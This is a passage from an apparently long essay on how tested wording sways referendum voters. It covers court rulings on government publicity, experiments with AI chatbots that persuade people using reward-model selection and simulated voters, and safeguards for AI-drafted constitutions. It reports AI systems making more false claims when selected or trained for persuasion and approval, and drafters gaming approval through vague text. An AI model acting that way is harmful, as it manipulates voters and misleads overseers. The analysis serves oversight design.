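| *McCrystal*, Ireland, 2012 | A booklet, website and advertisements on children's rights | Its information must be fair, equal and impartial |
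| Environmental Protection Agency, United States, 2015 | Social media messages supporting a water rule | It may argue for its policy but may not hide that it is the author |

In *Stanson*, a taxpayer sued California's parks director for using public funds to promote the loan, which voters had approved. The state's Supreme Court held that officials may not use public money to take sides in an election unless the legislature has clearly authorised it. Bumper stickers and television spots are plainly campaigning, but in less obvious cases, the court told judges to consider the material's style, tenor and timing.

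A careful council can satisfy that test with poll-tested wording. It could send out a calm, accurate leaflet about leaking roofs months before a vote, having chosen every sentence because it polled well. A judge who looks only at the leaflet will see facts. In 2009, California's Supreme Court ruled that the city of Salinas could publish a list of the services it planned to cut if voters repealed a tax. Voters needed to know what would follow from their choice, but the list was probably also the city's best argument.

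A California appeals court also ruled in 2008 that a regional transport agency in Santa Barbara County could spend public money surveying voters about a sales tax before the tax was on the ballot. Officials need to know whether a proposal has any chance, but the ruling means that taxpayers can end up paying to find the phrases that will later be used to persuade them.

Irish judges have been stricter. Patricia McKenna, a Green politician, challenged her government's campaign for a yes vote in the 1995 divorce referendum. A week before the vote, the Supreme Court ruled the spending unconstitutional because using everyone's money for one side treats voters unequally. Ministers could still argue for a yes, but not at public expense. The proposal passed by about 9,000 votes out of more than 1.6 million. The court later refused to annul the result because the person contesting it hadn't shown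 that the advertising changed it. The Swiss court that annulled the vote on the marriage penalty required only that the government's error might have changed the result.

After *McKenna*, the Irish government could still publish information, so the next dispute was over what counted as information. In 2012 it spent €1.1 million on a booklet, a website and advertisements about an amendment on children's rights. Mark McCrystal, a private citizen, argued that the material favoured the yes side. Two days before the vote, the Supreme Court agreed that parts of the booklet and website were not fair, equal and impartial. Of the four cases, this one comes closest to catching tested wording, because the judges examined whether text presented as information favoured one side. But households already had the booklet, the amendment passed with 58% of the vote, and a later attempt to overturn the result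 failed.

Under the Irish rule, a government may have good reasons for its proposal but be unable to pay to publicise them, while a wealthy private group can spend heavily against it. Ireland partly addressed this problem in 1998 by setting up an independent commission to explain referendums to voters.

American federal agencies have much more freedom. Since the 1950s, Congress has used spending laws to ban "publicity or propaganda" that it has not authorised, but it has not defined the phrase. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, interprets the ban as covering covert propaganda, self-promotion and purely partisan material.

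In 2014 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sought public support for a rule about which streams and wetlands federal law protects. It used Thunderclap, a service that posted one message from many people's social media accounts at once. About 980 people signed up, with some 1.8 million followers and contacts among them. The message began "Clean water is important to me" and asked the EPA to protect it. Readers couldn't tell that the EPA had written the message. In December 2015 the Government Accountability Office found that the message was covert propaganda, and that the agency had broken a separate ban on lobbying by linking to advocacy groups' pages that urged people to contact Congress.

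The GAO did not object to other social media posts in which the EPA openly promoted the same rule. Its test is therefore whether readers know who is speaking, not whether they learn what the rule does. Like the Contract's slogans, "Clean water is important to me" is a statement almost everyone agrees with, including people who would oppose the rule. Adding the EPA's name would not have made it more informative. The EPA, which disputed the finding, only had to report the improper spending to Congress and the president, because the GAO had no power to fine anyone.

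### The wordings that nobody has to reveal

A campaign can obey all these rules and still mislead people by publishing only its best test result. Suppose a council has ten possible titles for its school loan, and each would win 49% of the vote. Its pollster tries each title on a separate group of 500 people. There is about a 98% chance that at least one title scores above 50% by luck, and the highest score will average about 52.4%. The council publishes only the highest score, with the exact wording, sample size and margin of error. These details are accurate, but readers will wrongly conclude that most voters support the loan, because the usual margin of error doesn't account for picking the best of ten results.

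AAPOR's code requires a "balanced and accurate portrayal" of research results. Publishing one title out of ten arguably breaks that rule, but no one could enforce it without first finding out about the other nine.

Public bodies can't always keep such tests secret. Laws on access to government records may cover research that a council has paid for, and the German government's secret opinion reports became public because a politician sued for them. Private campaigns have no similar duty to disclose their research. Outsiders know about the marriage campaign's studies mainly because its organizers chose to describe them after winning.

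Campaigners have reasonable objections to a duty to publish every test. Opponents could use research they hadn't paid for, and a list of a campaign's weakest arguments would show them where to attack. Some campaigns might stop testing, and so miss problems such as a confusing title. In the United States, a law forcing private groups to publish their strategy would also face a constitutional free-speech challenge. Publishing the tests after the vote would remove much of the advantage to opponents, but voters couldn't use the information when deciding.

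Voters don't need the whole archive, though. For the school loan, they would learn a lot from seeing how much support the plain title and the title about leaking roofs each got. Anyone who noticed the nine-point gap could look up the cost before voting.

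## What happens when an AI system writes and selects the messages?

When an AI system writes many messages and keeps the ones that score best, people usually find the result a little more persuasive, and it is often less accurate. A consultant can test only as many wordings as the client can pay people to judge. An AI system can write a dozen in seconds and let a reward model pick one, so no one has to read the rest. In most experiments on this, researchers set the position and had the AI write the wording, as a client does with a consultant. The Habermas Machine instead takes the content of its statements from the people who then judge them.

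### Choosing the best of twelve replies

In the largest experiments, published in *Science* in December 2025, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, asked people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging typed messages with a model that argued for one side. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The effect, measured as the difference in final ratings from a control group that had no persuasive conversation, was 9.4 points in the average condition.

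To find out what selection adds, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations in which they knew how far each person's opinion had moved. The model learned to predict how persuasive a conversation would be if a given reply came next. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies, the reward model scored them, and the person saw only the one with the highest score. In a typical seven-turn conversation, a person would have read seven of at least 84 replies.

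Using a reward model to choose the messages added 2.3 points for two open models, which anyone can download and modify. The smaller one, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to 9. That put it level with GPT-4o as OpenAI offered it in August 2024, although the reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o. For commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, selection added only about 0.6 points on average. It made no difference in one study and added 0.8 points in another.

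Hackenburg and his colleagues suggest that commercial models gain less because their replies resemble one another, which leaves the reward model little to choose between. By the earlier arithmetic, the best of 12 drafts lies on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 lies 1.87 above it. If a perfect scorer had picked whole conversations, a gain of 2.3 points from 12 candidates would imply a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The commercial models' gain of 0.8 points from 20 candidates would imply about 0.4, close to the spread among the 2020 downballot advertisements. The real reward model made mistakes and picked single replies, so these figures are only a rough guide.

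Selection worked better than imitation. When the researchers trained the open models to copy about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, this added 0.3 points, which could be due to chance. Tailoring the argument to what the system knew about a person added about 0.4 points. But OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and the two differed only in their later training. A developer can evidently change a model's persuasiveness more than deliberate selection does, perhaps without meaning to.

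People who vote on a proposed set of rules may only read it, so the effect of written text matters too. Some participants read a 200-word message by GPT-4o instead of talking to it. The conversation was 2.9 points (41%) more persuasive, which means the message alone moved people by about 7 points. The figures for GPT-4.5 imply almost the same effect for a message alone.

### More facts, and more false ones

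The researchers also varied the instructions. Telling the model only to be as persuasive as it could produced an effect of 8.3 points, and telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence raised that to 10.6. Moral reframing, which puts an argument in terms of the listener's own moral values, did worse than the plain instruction, as did deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws people out about their own experiences. Across the instructions, each extra checkable claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

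Hearing more factual claims did not necessarily leave people better informed, because accuracy tended to fall where persuasion rose. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, according to an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals. When told to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right, compared with 78% under other instructions. Selection by the reward model cut the open models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Nobody had asked for falsehoods, but the reward model scored replies only for persuasion and did not penalise errors.

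The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims than under the ordinary information instruction but was no more persuasive. The number of false claims also didn't predict persuasion after the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Most likely, a model that makes more claims faster also makes more mistakes. If so, a developer could replace the false claims with true ones and lose little persuasive power. The messages could still mislead by leaving things out, as Pennsylvania's question about judges' retirement did.

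The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would have an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

### Newer models against advertisements and debaters

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested whether chatbots persuade people in the United States better than an ordinary advertisement does. Some people talked to a chatbot that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state tuition fees at state colleges, and others watched a video of 30 to 60 seconds making the same case. Compared with people who saw something unrelated, the chatbots raised support by 20 percentage points and the video by 13.5. The chatbots typically wrote about 600 words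 over seven turns, so part of their advantage may come from having people's attention for longer.

In a second experiment, in November 2025, Chen and colleagues had newer models argue against whatever each person already believed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won over the most people and Grok 4 the fewest, with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 in between. Only one conversation failed because a model declined to argue one side. In that conversation, Claude discussed both sides instead.

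Instructing the model to use facts had worked best in the British experiments, but here the result depended on the model. The instruction cut GPT-5's persuasive effect from 20 percentage points to 11, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was slightly more persuasive with it. As with campaign advertisements, a rule about what persuades people may not hold the next time.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses. They moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved people by 4.6 points more. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

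Most of this advantage came from how fast the AI could write. It sent replies of about 300 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it only tied with debaters who had since been coached. A human committee can take months over a constitution of a few pages, so speed would help an AI much less there, except by letting it try more drafts.

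Participants were also bad at noticing errors. Whether they thought the other side had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were also associated with about as much persuasion as true ones. A developer can't rely on the people ratifying a text to spot its factual mistakes.

The effects faded, however. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. When the 2026 team contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Fading would matter less for ratification, because an approved text stays in force after the persuasion wears off.

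Opposing arguments can offset tested wording, so one possible remedy is to give both sides the same AI. Hackenburg and Wagner's team point out that this would give power to the companies that build the systems, since they decide which positions a model will argue for. The problem is worse when a developer asks people to ratify its own model's values, because the developer would be a party to the vote and might also control the tool its opponents use.

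### Changing an opinion and getting a signature

Ratifying a text is an action, and most of these experiments measured only opinions. The closest test to a ratification vote used real petitions, which people could sign but not edit. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to British adults about one of eight petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Compared with a non-political chat, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

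The approaches that changed opinions most didn't win the most signatures. In the second study, arguing from facts about the issue was among the best ways to make people think well of a petition, but it was the worst of eight approaches at getting them to sign. It still raised signing by 16 points, compared with 24 for a mixture of all the approaches. In the first study, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was close to zero across 15 combinations of model and conversation type.

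One reason is that the conversations changed opinions mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. So a drafter who selects texts by their ratings could end up with a different text from one who selects by yes votes. Getting sympathisers to act on a view they already hold is also easier to defend than changing people's minds with claims they can't check.

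### Training on simulated voters

All these systems learned from real people or eventually had them as an audience. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, instead trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to please an audience played by a language model. For the election task, each model read a real candidate's biography and wrote two campaign statements. Twenty simulated voters with different personalities each commented on both statements and chose one.

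El and Zou trained models on these choices in two ways. The simpler method trained the model on the statement that most voters preferred. The other, "text feedback", also trained it to predict what the voters had thought of both statements. The trained models then competed against their untrained versions on candidates they hadn't seen. El and Zou used a separate AI system, whose accuracy human evaluators had checked, to detect disinformation and populist rhetoric in the statements.

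| Model and training method | Win rate against the untrained version | Statements with disinformation, before and after | Statements with populist rhetoric, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, preferred statements | 52.4% | 5.7% → 7.0% | 26.7% → 30.0% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Llama, preferred statements | 54.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% | 23.0% → 24.5% |
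| Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% | 23.0% → 25.0% |

Llama with text feedback gained the most, 4.9 points more than an even contest, and about 13 more statements in every thousand contained disinformation. (El and Zou's abstract puts this 4.9 next to a 22.3% rise in disinformation and a 12.5% rise in populism, but those two figures belong to Qwen with the simpler method.)

The increases are small in absolute terms, but they happened even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. Part of the reason is that the simulated voters compared two statements without seeing the biography, so an invented achievement could win votes but never lose them. Like the school loan, the candidate's record was fixed content, but the models began to misdescribe it as they searched for better wording.

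Training for approval didn't always make the text less honest. In a parallel test where the models wrote social media posts about news articles, Llama's rate of disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5% with text feedback, while Qwen's nearly tripled. Two small models are too few to show why the results differed.

El and Zou never tested the campaign statements on real voters. They did check one result from a sales task, in which Llama trained with text feedback wrote product descriptions. Real people preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), and the simulated customers had preferred it 55.9% of the time. The two rates are very close, but they are average preferences for electronic goods, about which few people have strong prior views, whereas voters usually already support a party.

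### How far can simulated respondents replace real ones?

A simulated respondent is a language model that answers survey questions as if it were a person with a given age, background and outlook. Simulated respondents appeal to campaigns because they make it cheap to test a thousand drafts, which no campaign could afford to do with real people. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) warns in its ethics statement that someone could use simulated publics to "pre-test manipulative messages at scale". It also advises against replacing surveys of people with simulations, especially for groups that appear little in the models' training data.

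The method's accuracy depends on what it has to predict. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* that most evaluations check whether the simulated answers have the right overall distribution, which a model can get right while being wrong about individuals. They propose a harder test, in which the model sees a person's answers to some survey questions and has to predict that person's answers to others in the same survey.

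A message tester needs to know how answers change when the wording changes. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) covers ways of validating simulations, including measuring how closely the simulated effects of message framing correlate with real ones. But a high correlation shows only that the simulation ranks the effects well, and the simulation could still get their sizes badly wrong.

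*Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) provides some evidence of that mistake. The study used a language model to make news more acceptable to readers from the other party. It then repeated an experiment on Republicans with 176 simulated Republicans, each matched to a real participant on age, race, gender, trust in the media and several other traits. The rewriting did make people more receptive, but the language model overestimated the effect.

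Suppose the plain title for the school loan would win 52% of real voters and the title about leaking roofs would win 61%, but simulated voters give them 54% and 70%. The council would pick the same title as it would after a real test, but expect a much bigger victory than it would get. A drafter can tolerate this error if the simulation exaggerates support for every draft to a similar degree. If it exaggerates support for some kinds of wording more than others, the drafter will sometimes pick the wrong one.

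Emotive political language may be one such case. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) asked six small open models how likely they were to endorse tweets about the war in Ukraine, on a scale from 1 to 5. The models' average score for ordinary tweets was about 3.4 whether they were told to answer as left-leaning or right-leaning users. For tweets with slogans, name-calling, loaded language or appeals to fear, the average was 2.4 when the models answered as left-leaning users and 3.4 when they answered as right-leaning users. The researchers didn't survey real users, so the gap could be accurate or a caricature. A campaign that tested an emotive slogan on these models wouldn't know whether the scores matched real partisans' reactions.

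### How the Habermas Machine works

The Habermas Machine also predicts what people will approve, but it starts by asking them what they think. Google DeepMind built it to find common ground in small groups and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who debate rationally under ideal conditions will come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on British adults, usually in groups of five. For each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, the procedure took about 15 minutes:

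1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A reward model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The system treats the predicted rankings as ballots in a simulated election and keeps the winner. The counting method stops near-identical candidates from splitting the vote.
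5. The system repeats this to produce several statements. The people rank them for real, and each privately writes a critique of the group's favourite.
6. The language model uses the critiques to write revised candidates, which go through the same selection. The people rank the results and then choose between the best original statement and the best revision.

The researchers compared the AI's first-round statements with ones written by human mediators, who had some training and could earn a bonus for each winning statement but weren't professionals. People preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. The AI's statements were somewhat longer, and people tend to prefer longer statements, but they still endorsed the AI's more after the researchers accounted for length. Outside raters also found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, though no better at including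 the minority's view.

Critiques improved the statements further. In the three main groups of participants, people preferred the revised statement between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have preferred it just because they had put effort into a critique, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the system ignored them for some statements. People ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

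Revising the statements in response to critiques also gave dissenters more weight. By the researchers' measure of similarity in meaning, minority opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements, equal to the minority's average share of the group, and 36% in the revisions. A message tester who needs 51% support has little reason to make that kind of concession.

In a later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) credit most of the high endorsement to the simulated election. This suggests that choosing well among the drafts mattered more than the model's skill in writing any one of them. The Habermas Machine therefore selects for approval much as the persuasive chatbots do, but its reward model compares statements that vary in content, and that content comes from the group. A high score can therefore mean that a statement is close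 to what people had already said they wanted.

It can't mean only that, because people's opinions also moved. After the discussions, the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question had widened by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Other groups, whose members only read and rated one another's opinions without any AI statements, came no closer to agreement.

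### Is agreement the same as deliberation?

Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, thinks the system leaves out most of what makes deliberation valuable. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, he objects that the participants never talk to one another. He argues that democratic discussion depends on people facing a disagreement and coming to understand and respect the other side, and the experiments measured none of this. A statement that everyone endorses might settle a dispute, or it might only be vague enough to cover it. Sætra also worries that people will examine a statement less critically because they assume a machine is neutral, and he calls the likely result a "consensus machine".

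The convergence of opinions raises a similar doubt. *Toward building deliberative digital media* discusses an earlier DeepMind system of this kind and includes the concern that simply showing people an AI's consensus statement may be "leading the witness". In the Habermas Machine experiments, people moved together after reading the AI's statements but not after reading one another's opinions. The statements may have helped people see what they share or may have persuaded them, and the result fits both explanations equally well.

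The researchers looked for signs of persuasion in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the British population. Every group discussed the same nine questions, and on some of them opinion shifted the same way across groups. For example, support for trying to reduce the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. If the AI were pushing people, groups whose statements leaned further towards one side should have moved further in that direction. The data showed a slight tendency to do so, but chance could easily explain it. This is some evidence against a strong bias, though a test on this scale could miss a modest one. It also couldn't detect a slant that was the same in every group.

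Part of Sætra's objection depends on the system's purpose. An agreed text is a poor substitute for a meeting if a neighbourhood wants its members to trust one another, but the Habermas Machine may be better than a tired committee if they only need a text they can accept. His point about vague wording matters in both cases, because selecting for endorsement does not favour a clear statement over one that each side can read in its own way. In their 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues accept that maximising endorsement in very large groups could produce short, bland statements with little content.

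To make the system safer, they also want people to treat its output as a proposal they can criticise, change or reject, and they say AI should not manipulate participants into agreement. They suggest showing participants how the reward model predicts they will vote, so that they can correct it. This could matter most for people who write in non-standard English, whose preferences a language model may predict less well. For a group of a thousand, they propose first finding agreement at a hundred small tables, then merging the tables' statements in stages so that anyone can check whether a table's view was lost.

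Other weaknesses would remain. The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, so if a group's opinions rest on a mistake, the statement it writes may too. The virtual assembly also had no expert testimony, which a real citizens' assembly would normally include. The system treats stated opinions as sincere, but someone who has used it several times might learn to exaggerate an opinion to pull the statement towards their own view.

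Participants in these experiments didn't have to live under the winning statement, so they lost nothing by endorsing one that glossed over their differences. Tessler and colleagues leave open whether people would still take part in good faith if the result had political consequences.

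## Which safeguards would work on an AI that drafts values for ratification?

Clarity tests, outside opponents and published drafts are the safeguards most likely to work on an AI that drafts values, if someone other than the developer runs them. A higher approval threshold looks less promising on its own, because a drafter that controls the content can reach it by making the text vaguer. There is little evidence so far, since past exercises have left the final decision with a developer or a research team.

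### Who drafts and who approves today

In an early exercise, Anthropic and a research group, the Collective Intelligence Project, had 1,002 American adults write statements about how a chatbot should behave and vote on one another's (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). Researchers turned the winning statements into a constitution and trained a model on it. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI had over 1,000 people in 19 countries rank sample answers and give their reasons, then used this input to revise its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

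Outside researchers in an OpenAI programme went further towards ratification. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, used GPT-4 to draft guidelines on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccines and wars, then put them to a public vote. Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Alignment*, asked the public to approve only general objectives and left mental health experts to write the rules for achieving them. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested AI agents that interview people and then argue for those people's views in a discussion with other agents.

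| Exercise | Who drafts | What selects the text | Who approves it | What the public sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huang and colleagues | The public, then researchers who merge and reword | Agreement across opinion groups | The public votes on single statements, not on the whole | Statements before the final rewording |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A reasoning model or a researcher | Agreement with people's rankings of answers | OpenAI's internal reviewers | Sample answers |
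| Konya and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4, then facilitators who take advice from experts and the public | Agreement in the least favourable demographic group, then the facilitators' judgment | About 1,000 people, in a vote that binds nobody | The whole policy, with reasons for and against |
| Konya and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4, then experts | The same measure, then a vote | About 300 people, also without binding force | The objectives, but not the rules |
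| Bell and colleagues | A language model | Prediction of past choices, or closeness of meaning | Nobody yet | Two finished constitutions to compare, in a survey |
| Anthis and colleagues | An AI "Policy Writer" | No score; the AI revises after each round | Nobody; people rate the process | The discussion and the resulting budget |

The companies have since gathered more opinions but still make the decisions themselves. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) introduced a text that directly shapes the model's behaviour. Many people inside and outside the company contributed to it, as did several Claude models (*Claude's Constitution*). Anthropic has also held talks with scholars and clergy from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, and hopes that these might inform the constitution (*Widening the conversation on frontier AI*). For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people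 want from AI*, an AI interviewer collected hopes and fears from users in 159 countries. At OpenAI, public feedback is one of several inputs to the Model Spec, and any employee can propose a change, which staff from many departments approve (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026).

### What the approval in these exercises covers

The score that Huang and colleagues used rewards agreement across groups. A program sorted people into two groups by how they voted, and a statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed multiplied by the share of the second. Suppose 99% of one group and 50% of another half its size agree with a statement. About 83% of everyone agrees, but the score is 0.50, well below the required 0.72. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That description seems accurate for any minority that the program didn't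 separate out as a group, since the score gives it no special protection.

The people who voted never approved the finished constitution. Researchers rewrote each statement as an instruction that their training method could use, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They tried to change as little as possible, but someone can want a chatbot to be respectful without wanting it to choose the most respectful answer over a more useful one.

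OpenAI's exercise kept the public further from the text. In its automated version, a reasoning model proposed changes to the Model Spec, and a second AI produced a ranking by applying the Spec. The process kept the changes that brought this ranking closer to people's own. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants, which it lists as a limitation. It also says that a process with so many automated parts may not provide enough legitimacy.

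A public vote doesn't solve the problem if the text is very general. The 2023 guidelines won 75% to 81% support. The 2024 objectives won 96% to 98%, compared with 76% for an earlier policy on mental health. Konya and colleagues suspect that people who disagree about which rules would work can still agree on what the rules should achieve. People may also find it easy to endorse a goal before anyone has said what they would have to give up for it. The public approved the objectives, but the experts' rules specify the behaviour. When experts judged whether each rule would help or hurt each objective, the average rule scored 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1.

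Anthis and colleagues ran into something similar with simulated people. In 1,000 discussions about rules for "swarms" of AI agents, the simulated participants agreed so easily that every discussion ended at the first opportunity. They rated their own group's policy 4.65 out of 5 for representing their views, but they also gave 3.97 to a policy from a group they hadn't been part of. Most of their approval evidently didn't depend on their own input. The researchers therefore switched to budgets, in which more money for one priority leaves less for the others.

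The researchers then tried the budget task with 746 real people. Average satisfaction was 6.9 out of 10 when an agent represented participants, 7.6 when participants joined the discussion themselves, and 6.1 when a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. Participants were rating the procedure, so a high score doesn't mean they would ratify the resulting policy. The researchers had told the agents that they could not accept or reject proposals on anyone's behalf.

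### What changes when the drafter is an AI

Cost is the most obvious difference. Each run of the 2023 process took about two weeks and cost about $10,000, mostly to pay participants. That is less than a citizens' assembly costs, but it still limits how many drafts anyone can test. A drafter that uses a reward model can test drafts without that limit, which makes the AI case worse.

An AI drafter that controls a proposal's content can move it closer to what people want, but it can also replace a definite rule with a popular generality. Approval scores alone don't show which it has done. Asking people to work within a budget or judge specific cases can partly show this, because it makes them choose between things they like.

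Opponents of an AI's draft could be much better equipped than most opponents of a ballot measure, because volunteers who can't afford a consultant could use an AI to find the draft's weaknesses and write the case against it. But the developer may control the best tools, and even equal access would not guarantee equal influence. When Anthis and colleagues gave simulated people agents built on five different models, the people with Claude Opus 5 agents pulled the final budget closest to their preferences, and the people with Mistral Large agents pulled it least.

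Instructions mattered too. Agents had more influence if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated exact numbers or spoke later. In a follow-up that used only Google's Gemini models, people whose agent spoke last of five ended up 1.75 percentage points closer to the group's budget than people whose agent spoke first. Each extra ten words per message brought them about 0.36 points closer. These effects are small, but people who don't know about them can't correct for them. A fair contest would have to give each side the same model, word limit and number of turns, and rotate who speaks last.

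The drafter may also write the explanation of what it drafted, as often happens with ballot measures. This matters more for a constitution, because voters are less likely to read the whole text. Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution mainly for Claude, and preferred precision to accessibility. People ratifying such a document would probably rely on a summary, and a drafter that wrote both could describe an unpopular clause in appealing terms. Developers can avoid some of this problem by writing mainly for human readers, the main intended audience of OpenAI's Model Spec.

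A rejected ballot measure usually takes months or years to return, whereas an AI drafter can produce a revision the same day. That is useful if the revision answers people's objections, as it did in the Habermas Machine. But repeated votes also give a bad proposal more chances to pass by luck. Suppose each attempt has an independent 10% chance of passing because of who happens to vote that day. The chance that at least one attempt passes is then 41% over five attempts (1 − 0.9⁵) and 65% over ten. These chances would be higher if the drafter learned from each rejection.

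Ratified values should be easier to reverse than many laws. A developer can amend the text and retrain the model, while a town that has borrowed $40 million and built a school still has to repay the loan. But a developer can't recall a model's weights after releasing them for anyone to download. And if the current model helps draft the next constitution, as Claude models did at Anthropic, a mistake in the first text could affect how the model helps correct it.

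The biggest advantage of the AI case is that developers can keep much better records. A program can log every draft and score automatically, and an auditor can rerun the program with the content fixed to see how much approval changes with the wording. Unlike with a consultant, a developer can also change what the system optimizes, for example by scoring how well people understand a draft instead of how much they like it. But an auditor can't tell from the objective alone what a model has learned from it. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

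### Separate authors and clarity tests

In Oregon, supporters and opponents of a ballot measure write its official explanation together. A similar committee could write the summary of AI-drafted values that ratifiers read, without seeing approval scores. This is an inference from ballot practice, not a published proposal for AI. The committee would still depend on the developer for facts about how training works, just as Swiss voters depended on their government for the number of couples who paid the marriage penalty.

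Even if another company's AI writes the summary, a drafter that knows which model will be used could still choose the summary. It could produce a thousand drafts, have the model summarise each one, and submit the draft whose summary scored best for approval. A human committee, or a model that the ratifiers pick after the draft is final, would be harder to game.

Britain tests referendum questions for clarity and bias before a vote. An equivalent test for an AI's draft would ask people who had read it how a model following it should act in specific cases. Konya and colleagues similarly suggested in 2023 measuring a policy's ambiguity by comparing how people interpret it across cases. If half the readers of "respect people's autonomy" think the model must help someone plan a dangerous climb, and half think it may refuse, then the people who approve that sentence are approving different rules.

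A list of test cases can't cover every conversation, and a drafter that knows the list can write clearly about those cases and vaguely about the rest. Independent testers should therefore choose the cases after the drafter has finished.

Before people ratify a draft, a developer can train a trial model on it and show them how the model behaves, whereas a council can't build a school for residents to look around before they vote on it. In the report on its 2025 exercise, OpenAI says that finding out what people support would require asking them about both a proposed change and its effects on the model's behaviour. The trial model might still behave differently once millions of people used it. The developer could also choose flattering examples, so ratifiers should be able to put their own questions to the model.

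### Opponents and discarded drafts

Oregon's citizens' panels give voters a case for and against a measure, written by people who aren't working for a client. Konya and colleagues tried a lighter version with AI-drafted policies. Before the final vote, they showed people reasons for and against the policy, which members of the public had supplied in an earlier round. The researchers concede that this approach may not meet the deliberative standards of a citizens' assembly. Facilitators chose the reasons partly by how many people agreed with them, so they could easily have left out a serious but unfamiliar objection.

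An outside group with its own AI and budget might find such objections. This stronger form is an inference from official voter pamphlets, which let a measure's opponents write their own argument. It could fail if the opponents also optimize for persuasion, since AI systems can argue persuasively while getting facts wrong. Ratifiers would then have two polished arguments and no way to choose between them. Opponents would help most by giving specific examples where the draft leads to a bad result, because ratifiers can check those against the text or the trial model.

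Polling codes require disclosure of the exact questions behind published results, but they don't require a campaign to reveal the wordings it rejected. An AI developer could publish both the questions it asked and the wordings it rejected. Some of this already happens. Huang and colleagues released their participants' votes and the code that selected the statements, and gave examples of statements that missed the cut. OpenAI released the public input it had collected and said that it had set some proposals aside. Publishing every complete draft with its approval score would go further. This suggestion is an inference from the gap in the polling codes.

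Few ratifiers would read a thousand drafts, but they could get most of the benefit from a one-page notice listing the number of drafts, the range of scores, the score of the plainest accurate version, and the winner's score when new people judged it. The log of drafts can also be incomplete. A developer could run unrecorded trials first, or train the drafter so thoroughly for approval that its first draft is already the winning one. Ratifiers would then see a notice that accurately lists one draft but doesn't show how it was optimized for approval. To find that out, an auditor would need the training objective and earlier versions of the drafter as well as the log.

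### Higher thresholds and second votes

In formal models, requiring more votes can force a proposer to supply better evidence. Konya and colleagues set such a requirement for AI in the 2024 project, keeping an objective only if it had more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every demographic group they examined. The second condition stops a large group from outvoting a small one, as long as someone has identified the small group in advance.

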